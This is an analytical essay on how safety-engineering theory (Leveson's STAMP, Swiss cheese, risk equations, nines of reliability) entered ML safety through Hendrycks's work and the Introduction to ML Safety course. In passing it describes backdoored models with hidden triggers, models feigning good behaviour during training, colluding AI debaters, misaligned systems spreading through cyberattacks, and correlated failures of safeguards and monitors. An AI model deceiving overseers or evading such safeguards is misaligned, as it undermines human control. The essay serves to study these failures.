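Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their figure as a simplified operational control structure adapted from Leveson's book. The figure is the most likely route for Rasmussen's ideas, since Leveson credits his pioneering work in her preface and dedicates the book partly to him. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not say which of her diagrams they adapted, but it is probably her general model of sociotechnical control. Its levels are much like Rasmussen's, from the legislature down to the work itself, but it has one column of levels for developing a system and another for operating it.

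The text of the guide is further evidence that Leveson's diagram was the source. In the notes to the x-risk sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika list possible indirect factors, including test requirements, safety constraints, certification, incident reports, whistleblowers, audits and operating procedures. These are all labels in the diagram. They also say that anomaly detection could help an organisation by automating parts of "problem reports and change reports", which are two more labels. So many shared labels are hard to explain as coincidence, because they are more specific than terms like "safety culture", which could have come from anywhere.

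Rasmussen's hierarchy of control therefore reached ML researchers second-hand and without his name. Judging by the guide's caption, only the operating side of the structure appears to have reached them. This is a little surprising in a paper that urges researchers to build in safety early, because early decisions belong on the development side, along with the hazard analyses and records of design reasoning that developers are supposed to pass on to operators.

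His account of drift had less influence. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that productivity and competition can lead teams to cut corners, and describe a system that "drifts into a more hazardous state" before an anomaly detector catches it. They have no equivalent of his boundaries or his explanation of why the drift goes in one direction.

Leveson keeps more of this, insisting that control structures change over time, especially where they include people, and that standards may take years to catch up with practice. In her example, American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios, which could not reach the helicopters' older ones in the mode the pilots were using. During the operation's more than three years without an accident, the Army and the Air Force had each adapted their procedures without telling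 the other. Commanders believed that coordination was working, including one who had regularly flown on the helicopters and seen nothing to change his mind.

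## What did the Introduction to ML Safety course teach?

While writing the guide with Mazeika, Hendrycks was also preparing a course, which he had begun around the end of 2021. The Center for AI Safety released the course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, online in August 2022, with free slides, assignments and videos of Hendrycks's lectures. It taught accident models alongside adversarial images and anomaly detectors, to students who had mostly come to learn about machine learning.

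### Why they built it

TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), evidently Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang under their usernames, posted *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* on 6 August on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people already worried about AI. They thought newcomers to AI safety would make little progress if simply handed a list of posts and papers. They recommended Richard Ngo's course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, for a conceptual overview, but they knew of none that introduced students to empirical, ML-based safety research, and none with the lectures, readings and assignments of a university course. Most existing material also assumed a reader unusually open to the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they wanted to reach ML researchers who were less receptive to it.

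They left out research areas with no empirical ML component. A strict reading of that rule would have excluded accident models too, so they justified those separately. They admitted it was unclear how far AI safety resembles the safety of cars, planes or ordinary software. But they argued that a "systems view" of safety offers abstract lessons that have worked across many industries, including some, such as information security and defence, that face powerful adversaries, much as AI safety does.

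The argument from many industries is reasonable. The one about adversaries is weaker, because the accident models in the course mostly describe systems that nobody is trying to break. For example, no enemy attack caused the Atlas missiles to blow up in their silos.

Students needed a solid background in machine learning and in deep learning, the branch that uses neural networks with many layers. For those without it, the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety*, a short description of the course, recommends several weeks of recorded lectures from MIT, then others from the University of Michigan or New York University. It lists no prerequisites in engineering or social science.

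In August 2022 the course had seven parts and 23 lectures, two of them still to come.

| Part | Lectures | Programming assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | 1 |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | 0 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | 1 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; detecting emergent behaviour | 2 |
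| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (forthcoming); machine ethics | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for improved decision-making; ML for cyberdefence; cooperative AI | 0 |
| Additional existential risk discussion | X-risk overview; possible existential hazards; safety-capabilities balance; risks from human-AI coevolution (forthcoming); review and conclusion | 0 |

Three lectures, 13 per cent of the total, covered hazard analysis, and only one of them was about theories of accidents. Most of the other lectures taught ML techniques and why they matter. In the trojans lecture, for example, students learned how an attacker can tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, and then does what the attacker wants. They also wrote code to detect such models. The course's designers were interested in this mainly because similar methods might detect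 a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave.

### Breaking risk into parts

Hazard analysis began with risk decomposition, in which students learned to stop treating risk as a single quantity. Besides the hazard, the source of danger itself, they had to consider exposure, the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability, whatever makes them more susceptible to damage. In the case of influenza, the hazard depends on how common and how severe the virus is, exposure on how often a person meets carriers, and vulnerability on age and general health. The lecture combined these in an equation:

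Risk = vulnerability × hazard exposure × hazard

The hazard term covers both probability and severity. The lecture also discussed the ability to cope after something goes wrong, which matters especially for existential risks because they leave little chance to recover.

Hendrycks then matched the terms of the equation to areas of ML research. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety lowers risk more generally. These quantities may not be ones that can be multiplied, but the scheme gave students a way to explain what a project was for. Someone who made an image classifier harder to fool could say that the work reduced vulnerability, and then ask whether vulnerability was the main problem in that setting.

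### Four accident models in one lecture

The accident models lecture started with three common engineering tools: FMEA, the bow tie and the Swiss cheese model. For FMEA, students learned to rank a system's possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

Hendrycks then criticised all three for assuming linear causality, the simple chain of causes that he and Mazeika also rejected in their guide. He taught that this assumption fails in a complex system because the whole has properties that can't be worked out by studying the parts separately. The last model he covered was STAMP, which treats safety as one of these emergent properties and can represent causes that do not form a chain.

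Students therefore met the older models partly as steps towards Leveson's, which is roughly how she presents them. *Schedule*, a copy of the course website from around January 2023, lists defence in depth, nonlinear causality and emergence among the lecture's topics. It does not list Perrow's normal accidents, Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary or high reliability organisations. The list is only an outline, so Hendrycks may have mentioned these in passing, but none was a main topic. The website offers written notes for many of the ML lectures but only recordings and slides for the three on hazard analysis.

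The list also omits STPA, the hazard-analysis procedure that Leveson spent four sessions on in her own course. Hendrycks covered four models in one lecture, so students could learn how Leveson understands accidents and why she distrusts root causes, but could hardly have learned to carry out her analysis.

Hendrycks later cited Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* in *Safety Engineering*, a chapter of his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

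### Black swans

A black swan, in the sense Nassim Taleb popularized, is an extreme event that people did not expect. The third hazard-analysis lecture explained why such events matter more in some settings than in others.

When many small independent influences add together, their total tends to follow a bell curve, and very large values are extremely rare. Human height behaves roughly like this, so one more tall person hardly changes the average of a crowd. When the influences multiply, the logarithm of the result is a sum, so the logarithm tends to follow a bell curve. The result then has a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of very large values. Some multiplicative processes have even heavier tails and produce a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^−α for some positive constant α. Doubling *x* divides that chance by 2^α, however large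 *x* already was, so if α is 1, the chance halves.

Taleb calls this second kind of world "Extremistan". City populations belong to it, because one very large city can hold more people than hundreds of towns. In Extremistan, a safety engineer cannot use the worst event on record to estimate the worst possible event. Hendrycks applied the idea to existential risks, which students could think of as far out in the tail. The later lecture on black swan robustness covered how to build models that can withstand extreme or unfamiliar conditions.

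This lecture draws more on Taleb than on accident research. Its explanation also differs from Perrow's, because a normal accident can start with small failures in a plant whose daily fluctuations are ordinary. A student who knew only about long tails would expect extreme events but not know where to look for them.

### Written questions and optional readings

ML students learned the course's technical material by using it, but they learned the safety science mostly by answering questions about it. The part on hazard analysis ended with written questions, an assignment that a later online run called "Risk Models", and students wrote no code for it. In the robustness part they implemented several adversarial methods, and in the monitoring part they had one programming assignment on anomaly detection and another on trojans. The assignments differed because a student cannot train an accident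 model on a dataset.

In the later online run, from about 2023, the required reading for the week on safety engineering included nothing on safety engineering. Students chose between a pair of essays on AI, one of which argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover, and a technical paper on misleading programs that answer questions about a text.

The safety science was in the optional readings. About seven of the 18 entries concerned power laws and related distributions, and only about five dealt with accidents or engineering safety. Those five were well chosen and included an introduction to STAMP, Leveson's criticism of the bow tie, Cook's short essay on how complex systems fail, and a paper in which Leveson and two colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Students who read them could learn that safety scientists disagree,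 although they would get Perrow's side from his critics.

### Systemic safety, with little about organisations

The three lectures on systemic safety came near the end of the course. TW123 and colleagues introduced the topic as using AI to improve "sociotechnical factors like decision making ability and safety culture". One lecture was on decision-making, but none was on safety culture.

The lecture on decision-making covered forecasting, as the 2021 agenda had, and ML systems that help people brainstorm. Its designers expected AI to change the world quickly and thought institutions would need better judgement to keep up. The cyberdefence lecture covered the agenda's proposals for detecting intruders and patching code, along with fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program many strange inputs to see what breaks. The course taught this partly because reckless people might steal powerful AI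 systems, and partly because a misaligned system might itself spread through cyberattacks.

Cooperative AI came from game theory. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by changing plans alone. If both hunt hares, they are also in an equilibrium, but one that is worse for both. The lecture considered how AI systems might reach the better outcome and the danger that research on cooperation might help them collude.

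This lecture came closest to Leveson's point about the Mars Polar Lander, that sound parts can combine badly. The course's designers similarly argued that aligning each AI system separately may not produce a good outcome in a world with many of them. But they applied this point to interactions between AI systems, and gave much less attention to the people running those systems and the companies that employ them.

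### The first students

Students took the course before its public release. On 4 May 2022, TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) invited undergraduates to apply for a paid summer programme in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. The programme was to run remotely for nine weeks, from 20 June to 19 August. Woodside wrote in a comment that the organisers had seen the need for it only a few weeks earlier. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, provided the money through its regranting programme.

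Applicants needed to know differential calculus and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, but no machine learning. They also had to be able to write programs in Python or learn to do so quickly. On the form, *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application*, they gave the school they would attend in October and the year of their degree they would be in. School-leavers about to start university could apply, and Woodside said the programme might also take graduate students, depending on the strength and number of the undergraduates. Applications closed on 31 May. The number of places depended partly on how many teaching assistants the organisers could recruit.

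Students worked 30 to 40 hours a week, mostly on their own schedules, with office hours and shared work sessions for support. They received $4,500 for finishing, or $4,000 if they had a conflict in the last week and skipped the final project. The first two weeks used MIT's material on machine learning, and the next three covered deep learning. Hendrycks's course ran from week six to week eight, so the public announcement came while students were still taking it.

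The course covered accident models in week six, which began on 25 July. That week, students also had to watch the introduction, the deep learning review and both robustness lectures, and a deep-learning assignment was due. If each of the seven lectures took an equal share of the time, hazard analysis took 13 to 17 hours, or about 5 per cent of the summer. This estimate is probably too high, because the assignment also took time.

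Later students spent a larger share of the course on safety engineering, but less time on it overall. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, an advertisement for an online version, describes eight weeks at five hours a week, with a discussion led by a teaching assistant. One of the eight weeks covered safety engineering. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* advertised a run from 12 June to 14 August and recommended the course to people with ML backgrounds who wanted careers in empirical AI safety research. The Center did not repeat the full summer programme in 2023.

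Hendrycks and his colleagues had built the course partly for ML researchers who were not already concerned about existential risk. But their first students were young people who had applied because they were interested in AI safety research, and most had little ML background. Teaching them that summer could show whether the lectures were clear and the assignments worked, but not much about how sceptical ML researchers would react.

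In *Intro to Safety Engineering*, a participant offered an online talk on what they had learned in the programme, simple enough for high school students. The talk was to cover examples of failures in bridges, cars, spacecraft and chemical factories, along with risk equations, FMEA and STAMP. It would also cover fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Fault trees are not on the course's list of topics, so the participant may have read further.

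### One set of lectures under several names

The safety part of the course had three names, but its three lectures kept their titles. It was called risk management background in the May 2022 plan for the summer programme, hazard analysis in the August announcement, and safety engineering on the website by about January 2023. The later advertisement for the online version still used hazard analysis. The topics for these lectures are the same in the 2023 copy of the site and in the copy from 20 March 2026 preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course*.

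"A Systems View of Safety" is an exception. The Center for AI Safety's description lists a lecture with this title between risk decomposition and black swans, where the announcement and the later websites have accident models. The description is undated and seems to mix material from different times. It uses the later heading "Safety Engineering", but it also lists a lecture on "improved epistemics", a phrase from the May 2022 plan that had become "improved decision-making" by August. The lecture titles are therefore probably left over from an early outline whose headings somebody later updated. The older title showed that the lecture favors Leveson's systems view, while the newer one sounds more neutral, even though the lecture ends with STAMP.

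Other parts of the course changed more. The promised lecture on human-AI coevolution became "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", a lecture on whether evolutionary pressures might act on AI systems.

### An oil and gas engineer's review

An engineer who had worked on safety in oil and gas exploration and extraction watched the videos and wrote *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer had no working experience in ML and warned that some criticisms might only show how a student could misunderstand the material. Woodside read a draft and added replies.

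The engineer recognised the accident models from industry and thought the lecture gave a great overview of them. The Swiss cheese model seemed especially valuable because several imperfect barriers might together keep risk reasonably low. But the four research areas (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) seemed fuzzy. The engineer asked why a model would not be aligned if its goals carry over robustly from training to use.

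A model can be robust and still have the wrong goal. The boat-racing agent is a fairly good example. It crashed into other boats because its designers had rewarded it for points, and a more robust version would have kept crashing into them even in worse conditions.

However, another of the engineer's examples shows that the areas overlap. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the corner. The failure appears only in unfamiliar surroundings, which makes it a robustness problem, but the mouse is also pursuing the wrong goal, which makes it an alignment problem. This overlap hardly matters to a student looking for a thesis topic, but it matters more in the risk equation, where robustness and alignment are supposed to reduce different terms, because a single improvement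 could count twice.

Systemic safety is also a fuzzy category because only some of it acts as a barrier. The draft version of *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* describes the four areas as barriers in a Swiss cheese model, and the engineer doubted that systemic safety was a barrier on its own. Woodside replied that some of it was, such as stopping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. He was right about that example, but a program that helps a government forecast a war is different. It affects the judgement of those who decide which barriers to build, rather than standing between a faulty model and the people it might harm.

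The engineer also doubted that monitoring is a preventive barrier, arguing that it identifies hazards after a company has deployed a model and does not stop the deployment. This partly misunderstands the course, which counted transparency and trojan detection as monitoring. Researchers can use both to examine a model before its release.

The review makes nearly the opposite complaint about the bow tie diagram. Hendrycks had put monitoring on the right, among the recovery measures, but the engineer wanted it on the left, with prevention. If an alarm sounds when a floor is wet, people may walk around the puddle or mop it up, but the alarm doesn't make a fall hurt less. Woodside made a similar point about anomaly detection, which could stop people from using an AI system when it would be dangerous.

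The two complaints are compatible if each assumes a different dangerous event in the middle of the diagram. If that event is the release of a harmful model, an alarm after release is too late to prevent it, but if the event is the harm itself, the same alarm may come in time. Neither the engineer nor Woodside discussed who would have the authority to act on the alarm.

The choice of central event matters even more for existential risk. The engineer pointed out that a bow tie with an existential catastrophe in the middle has nothing useful on its right side, because there is no way to recover. The engineer proposed putting two measures on the left, screening models for dangerous capabilities and increasing their size gradually, and one on the right, a working off-switch for trouble found after deployment. This diagram makes sense if the central event is earlier and less final, such as a company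 losing control of a model.

The engineer noticed that STAMP did not seem to appear again after the lecture that introduced it, and could not see its relevance to a field that had not yet had a large accident to investigate. The first point is a serious criticism of the course, but the lack of accidents is a poor reason to set STAMP aside, because Leveson developed STPA for use before anything has gone wrong. Students could have tried a small version of STPA in the later lecture on emergent behaviour. Suppose a company's managers believe their language model cannot write malicious code, but nobody has tested it since the last round of training. Students could have asked which decisions depend on that belief, who would find out if it became false, and whether that person could delay the release.

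## Do the risk equation, the nines of reliability and the Swiss cheese picture hold up?

STAMP gives an analyst questions to ask but doesn't produce a number. Newcomers to ML safety also encountered tools that look more mathematical. The risk equation multiplies three quantities, a scale of "nines" measures reliability, and the Swiss cheese picture involves arithmetic when someone asks how often all the slices fail together.

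### The wet floor

The risk equation first appears in a footnote to the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues multiply a hazard's prevalence by people's exposure to it and by its harmful effect, and illustrate this with a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor faster stands for systemic safety. A warning sign stands for monitoring, because people who heed it are less exposed. Youth stands for robustness, because a fall is more dangerous for an elderly person. They say alignment makes a system inherently less hazardous, but they give no wet-floor example for it. A tile that isn't slippery when wet would fit.

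The 2022 guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika uses the same equation as the course, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and matches its terms to the research areas in the same way, with systemic safety able to lower all three. Its industrial example works well. A company can reduce the risk from a chemical leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building the plant far from towns, or giving its workers protective clothing. The equation would help a manager who had thought only of the clothing see the other two options.

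The mapping is weaker for ML because the vulnerable party changes. In the wet-floor example, the vulnerable party is the person who slips. In robustness research, it is the model, which an attacker or a strange input can push into error. The people the model then harms are as vulnerable as before. Alignment researchers treat the model itself as the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the areas tackle different terms "for a given hazard", but it is hard to name one hazard for which this works. If the hazard is an altered stop sign, robustness makes the car less vulnerable, but alignment has little to contribute. Alignment does reduce the hazard when it is a model with harmful goals, like the boat-racing agent, but robustness does not.

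The multiplication sign is also a problem, because the terms can affect each other. Halving each of the three would cut the risk to an eighth only if they were independent numbers. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's example, a driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down and reduce vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. But a driver who feels safer in a belt may speed up and lose part of the benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this problem by calling the equation "notional" and saying that "×" "merely indicates interaction". They also suggest weighting each hazard by its probability to get an expected risk, but their hazard term already includes prevalence, so a student could count the same frequency twice.

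The risk equation is a decent checklist when used as intended. Researchers can use it to remember that a severe hazard does no harm if nobody encounters it, and that there is usually more than one way to make an accident less likely.

### Dividing by zero

Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the product by "Ability to Cope". They reason that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. Existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, so "this equation shows the risk of such events is limitlessly great".

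The notional equation doesn't show that risk becomes limitless when people can't recover. If the multiplication sign only means that the terms interact, the division sign can't mean more than that either. The equation supports a more modest claim, that risk grows as people become less able to recover. To get a limitless risk, a reader has to treat the terms as actual numbers again, hold the numerator above zero and let the denominator shrink towards zero, where the fraction is undefined.

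Under this arithmetic, every existential hazard would have the same infinite risk, whether its chance of happening was one in ten or one in a billion. A project that halved the chance would leave the risk infinite, so researchers couldn't use the equation to choose between projects. In the guide's next passage, Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tenfold cut in the probability of catastrophe as a large gain, which makes sense only if the risk is finite.

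The infinity comes from the decision to divide. Let C be the share of the harm that recovery would undo, from 0 to 1, and write instead:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability × (1 − C)

In this version, too, risk rises as the ability to cope falls. But when C is zero, the risk equals the product of the other terms, which may be enormous but is finite. Nothing in the guide supports using division instead.

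A better argument for taking existential risk especially seriously, which Hendrycks and Mazeika also make, is that people can investigate an ordinary accident and do better next time, but cannot do so after an existential catastrophe. This argument does not need the equation. Someone may also believe that losing humanity's whole future would be incomparably worse than any ordinary disaster. That is a value judgement, and the zero in the equation gives people who reject it no reason to change their minds.

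### From nines of safety to nines of reliability

The nines come from the mathematician Terence Tao. Engineers already used them to describe how often a service is available or how pure a material is, and Tao (2021), in *Nines of safety*, proposed using them for the chance of avoiding death, accident or illness. If *p* is the probability of the good outcome, the number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

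A 90 per cent chance of success is one nine of reliability, and 99.99 per cent is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. The chance of surviving a round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is about 0.8 nines. The scale shows differences that percentages obscure. Success rates of 98 and 99 per cent look alike, but the second means half as many failures. As Tao told a reader, going from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.3 nines, while going from 50 to 51 per cent adds only 0.01.

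Suppose researchers cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, adding one nine of reliability. If the yearly chance then stays constant, the average wait rises from about 100 years to about 1,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika make this argument more generally, "simplistically supposing" a Poisson process, in which catastrophes arrive at random at a steady rate. They conclude that each added nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, so extra nines do not bring steeply diminishing returns.

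Whether each added nine of reliability brings a smaller benefit depends on how the benefit is measured. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, which adds one nine, raises the chance of survival to about 90 per cent, a gain of 54 percentage points. Another nine raises the chance of survival to 99 per cent, a gain of fewer than nine points. The average wait for a catastrophe still grows tenfold with each nine, but most of the added years lie in the distant future, and the yearly chance would have to stay fixed all that time.

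A constant rate is an odd assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI. If the danger instead lasts ten years, at 1 per cent a year, and then disappears, an extra nine raises the chance of getting through those years from about 90 to 99 per cent. That gain is well worth having, but if nearly all of humanity's future lies beyond the ten years, the expected length of that future grows by about a tenth rather than tenfold.

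A number of nines also means little without a period and a population. Tao points out that the number falls when more people are exposed or when they are exposed for longer. By his conversion table, going from a day to a year subtracts 2.6 nines, so a machine with four nines of safety per day has about 1.4 per year, and nearly a 4 per cent chance of failing within the year. The guide's definition specifies neither a period nor a population, only "an event with a success probability". A student who reads that a language model refuses dangerous requests with four nines of reliability also needs to know how many such requests it receives, because it would fail to refuse about 100 out of a million.

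Hendrycks and Mazeika also renamed Tao's nines of safety "nines of reliability", although Leveson carefully distinguishes reliability from safety. The formula works for either property, since *p* can be the probability of anything. Whatever the name, *k* measures safety if *p* is the chance that no catastrophe happens, and reliability if *p* is the chance that a part meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts had met their specifications.

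Researchers risk measuring the reliability of single components instead of whole systems, because components are easier to test. They can run an anomaly detector on thousands of examples and report its error rate in nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that such detectors can add nines to a whole system, which is plausible, but researchers can't tell how many from the detector's score alone.

There is no record of existential catastrophes to measure. Nuclear engineers once had a similar problem with major reactor accidents. According to *Your Book Review*, an essay on the book *Safe Enough?*, the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen (not the Danish Jens Rasmussen) proposed calculating the probabilities of the chains of component failures that could cause a disaster. This method requires a list of the chains and a failure rate for each component. An ML model is made of learned weights rather than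 valves and pumps, and nobody knows the failure rate of a weight. Such calculations can mislead even for reactors, since the engineers' figure for plants of the Chernobyl design, one of which exploded in 1986, amounts to four nines of reliability a year.

Someone relying only on a clean record would have to wait about 3,000 accident-free years to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of an accident was below 0.1 per cent.

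The scale is more useful for setting a target. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compares the safety thresholds of several fields using log odds, log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), which almost equals the number of nines when *p* is close to 1. Zamalloa-Chion observes that most fields demand very high probabilities of safety, although they have much less at stake than human extinction. A regulator could use either scale to state how safe an AI system must be, even before anyone knew how to prove that a system meets that standard.

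### Three slices and a rushed launch

Tao connected his scale to the Swiss cheese model by likening each nine to a slice with holes covering a tenth of it. The nines of several precautions therefore add up, but his proof requires the precautions to work independently.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a company protects an AI system with three safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a rushed launch disables all three 5 per cent of the time. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10 per cent, let it fail about 5.3 per cent of the time when there is no rush. The chance that all three fail is now:

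0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

This is about 5 per cent, fifty times higher than before.

| Safeguards (illustrative numbers) | All fail together | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Three, sharing the rushed launch | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| Ten, sharing the rushed launch | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| Three sharing it, plus an independent one that fails 30% of the time | 1.5% | 1.8 |

An engineer who tested the safeguards one at a time would find a 10 per cent failure rate in both of the first two cases, and so could not tell the cases apart. Adding seven more safeguards of the same kind barely reduces the danger, whereas halving the number of rushed launches nearly halves it. In this example, the manager who sets the launch date affects safety more than the engineer who builds the next safeguard, but the Swiss cheese picture doesn't include the launch date.

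If the rushed launch disabled all three safeguards only 0.1 per cent of the time, this rare shared cause would still roughly double the rate at which the otherwise independent safeguards fail together.

A leak of poisonous gas at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. Chambers writes in *A Hazard Analysis of Human Factors in Safety-critical Systems Engineering* that one common fault, a failure to follow safe operating procedures, disabled four separate measures meant to keep the gas from escaping. Multiplying the four failure rates together would have greatly understated the risk, because that calculation assumes the measures fail independently.

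Multiplying the defences' failure probabilities is a mistake because it assumes that they fail independently. James Reason's account of latent failures doesn't require this assumption, since it allows for a single latent failure that affects several defences. The Swiss cheese picture alone doesn't show this possibility, because holes drawn at random in separate slices look independent.

### A simplified figure in a course that taught STAMP

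The 2021 agenda ends with a drawing of its four research areas as slices of cheese. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that one slice is not enough because even a system with well-chosen objectives might pursue the wrong goal after an extreme event, or run on software that an attacker has broken into. People would also still need to watch for unexpected abilities. The course kept the same four areas. Its students heard the Swiss cheese model criticised in one lecture, then spent most of the remaining lectures on those areas.

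The agenda's use of the figure has a fair defence. The agenda calls it a "highly simplified model" and describes the four problems as "interconnected and interdependent". Its lesson, that the field should not put all its effort into one area, requires only that the layers sometimes fail separately, not that they be independent. Leveson herself allowed that models based on chains of events work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems.

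But the interdependence they describe is a reason to trust the figure less. They point out that anomaly detection helps catch systems that exploit flaws in their objectives, spot suspicious activity on a network, and trigger fail-safes. They present this as an advantage, and it is one while the detector works, but a blind spot in the detector could open holes in the alignment, monitoring and systemic safety slices at the same time.

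The slices in the agenda's figure are also unusual because each is a field of research, which has no failure rate. In a chemical plant, each slice is a device or a procedure, and someone can estimate how often it fails. The figure can persuade a student to work on a neglected field, but it can't show how much safer four fields are than three.

The course could have used STAMP to fix the Swiss cheese picture. After drawing the slices, students could have asked what information each safeguard relied on and who could switch it off. Two safeguards that depend on the same faulty measurement or the same overworked manager are likely to fail together, and a diagram of controllers and feedback would show this shared dependence.

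### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since appealed to defence in depth, the principle of using several protections so that safety survives if some fail. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to whether AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions. They calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail together 10 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time.

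Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave well with seven conditions that might make those techniques fail. In the most widely used technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the answers people prefer. In a second, another AI system rates the answers, following written principles, and in a third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They found that these three techniques share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be well behaved, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing one.

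Other techniques have fewer weaknesses in common. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, might expose a model that was pretending but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion between systems wouldn't undermine it, but a model that had learned to deceive early might fool it. Dung and Mai suggest that the two together could prevent almost all of the failures they considered, though by their analysis both are vulnerable to a model that carries its training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

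They also recommend that researchers often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the rest. The last row of the table above shows why. Adding a fourth safeguard that fails independently 30 per cent of the time cuts the joint failure rate by more than two thirds, while adding one that fails only 10 per cent of the time but is affected by the same rushed launch as the others hardly changes it.

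Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning about the techniques, without experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions, so a shared weakness does not prove that their failures are correlated. They do cite one experiment, from 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and found that the usual kinds of safety training, even in combination, could fail to remove it. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the result shows that these methods can fail together but not how often they do.

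Dung and Mai's study covers how developers train and design models. It leaves out the monitoring of models in use, safety evaluations and the organisations that run them, so a rushed launch could not appear among its seven conditions. One of the seven does involve organisations, since a company may be unwilling to spend money on safety or to accept a less capable product for its sake. The three techniques that share the most weaknesses are cheap because they fit the standard way of training a model, and Dung and Mai trace many of those weaknesses to that same method. A company in a hurry to match its competitors would therefore tend to choose the layers most likely to fail together.

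## How were ML researchers taught to think about safety culture and indirect causes?

A hurry to launch can weaken several safeguards at once, but testing the safeguards would not reveal that cause. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that AI safety researchers should take such indirect causes seriously and give credit to work that might influence them. They made the argument in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts for online forums where people who worried about AI debated what to do. Most of the argument is in the third post, on complex systems, and Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a shorter version in their guide.

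### The question about direct impact

People discussing ML safety often asked how a research project would directly reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the question was well meant but too narrow. By direct impact they meant an effect that follows from a "simple, short, and deterministic causal chain". An off-switch has such a chain because someone can press it when an AI system misbehaves, and the system stops. Benchmarks, fellowships and rules protecting whistleblowers do not, so a funder who insists on direct impact will tend to reject them. Hendrycks and Woodside compared the search for a single safety mechanism to thinking that computer security is all about firewalls.

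Hendrycks and Woodside take their premises largely from Leveson. Engineers often divide a system into parts, analyse each part and combine the results. In *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, a set of slides on STAMP, Leveson (2019) lists the assumptions behind this method: dividing the system doesn't distort what they are studying, each part works independently, there are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and interactions can be examined in pairs. Hendrycks and Woodside reject these assumptions almost one by one, in closely matching words. They also repeat her reason for not falling back on statistics, that complex systems have too much internal structure. This is good evidence that they worked from one of her introductory talks.

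Hendrycks and Woodside also liked systems theory because they hoped that lessons shared by many dangerous technologies would apply to AI better than lessons from one. People disagreed about whether making AI safe resembled making a rocket, a power plant or a computer program safe, and every comparison failed in some respect. Hendrycks and Woodside described drawing on many technologies as a way to avoid overfitting, the ML term for learning the quirks of particular examples instead of the general pattern.

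They then gave everyday examples of causes that matter greatly even though nobody can trace a single outcome to them. Growing national wealth reduces child mortality, but nobody can say which child it saved. Some smokers never get cancer, but not smoking is still a good way to avoid it. Leveson similarly argues in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* that if a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect, smoking would not cause lung cancer, because some smokers never get the disease and some non-smokers do.

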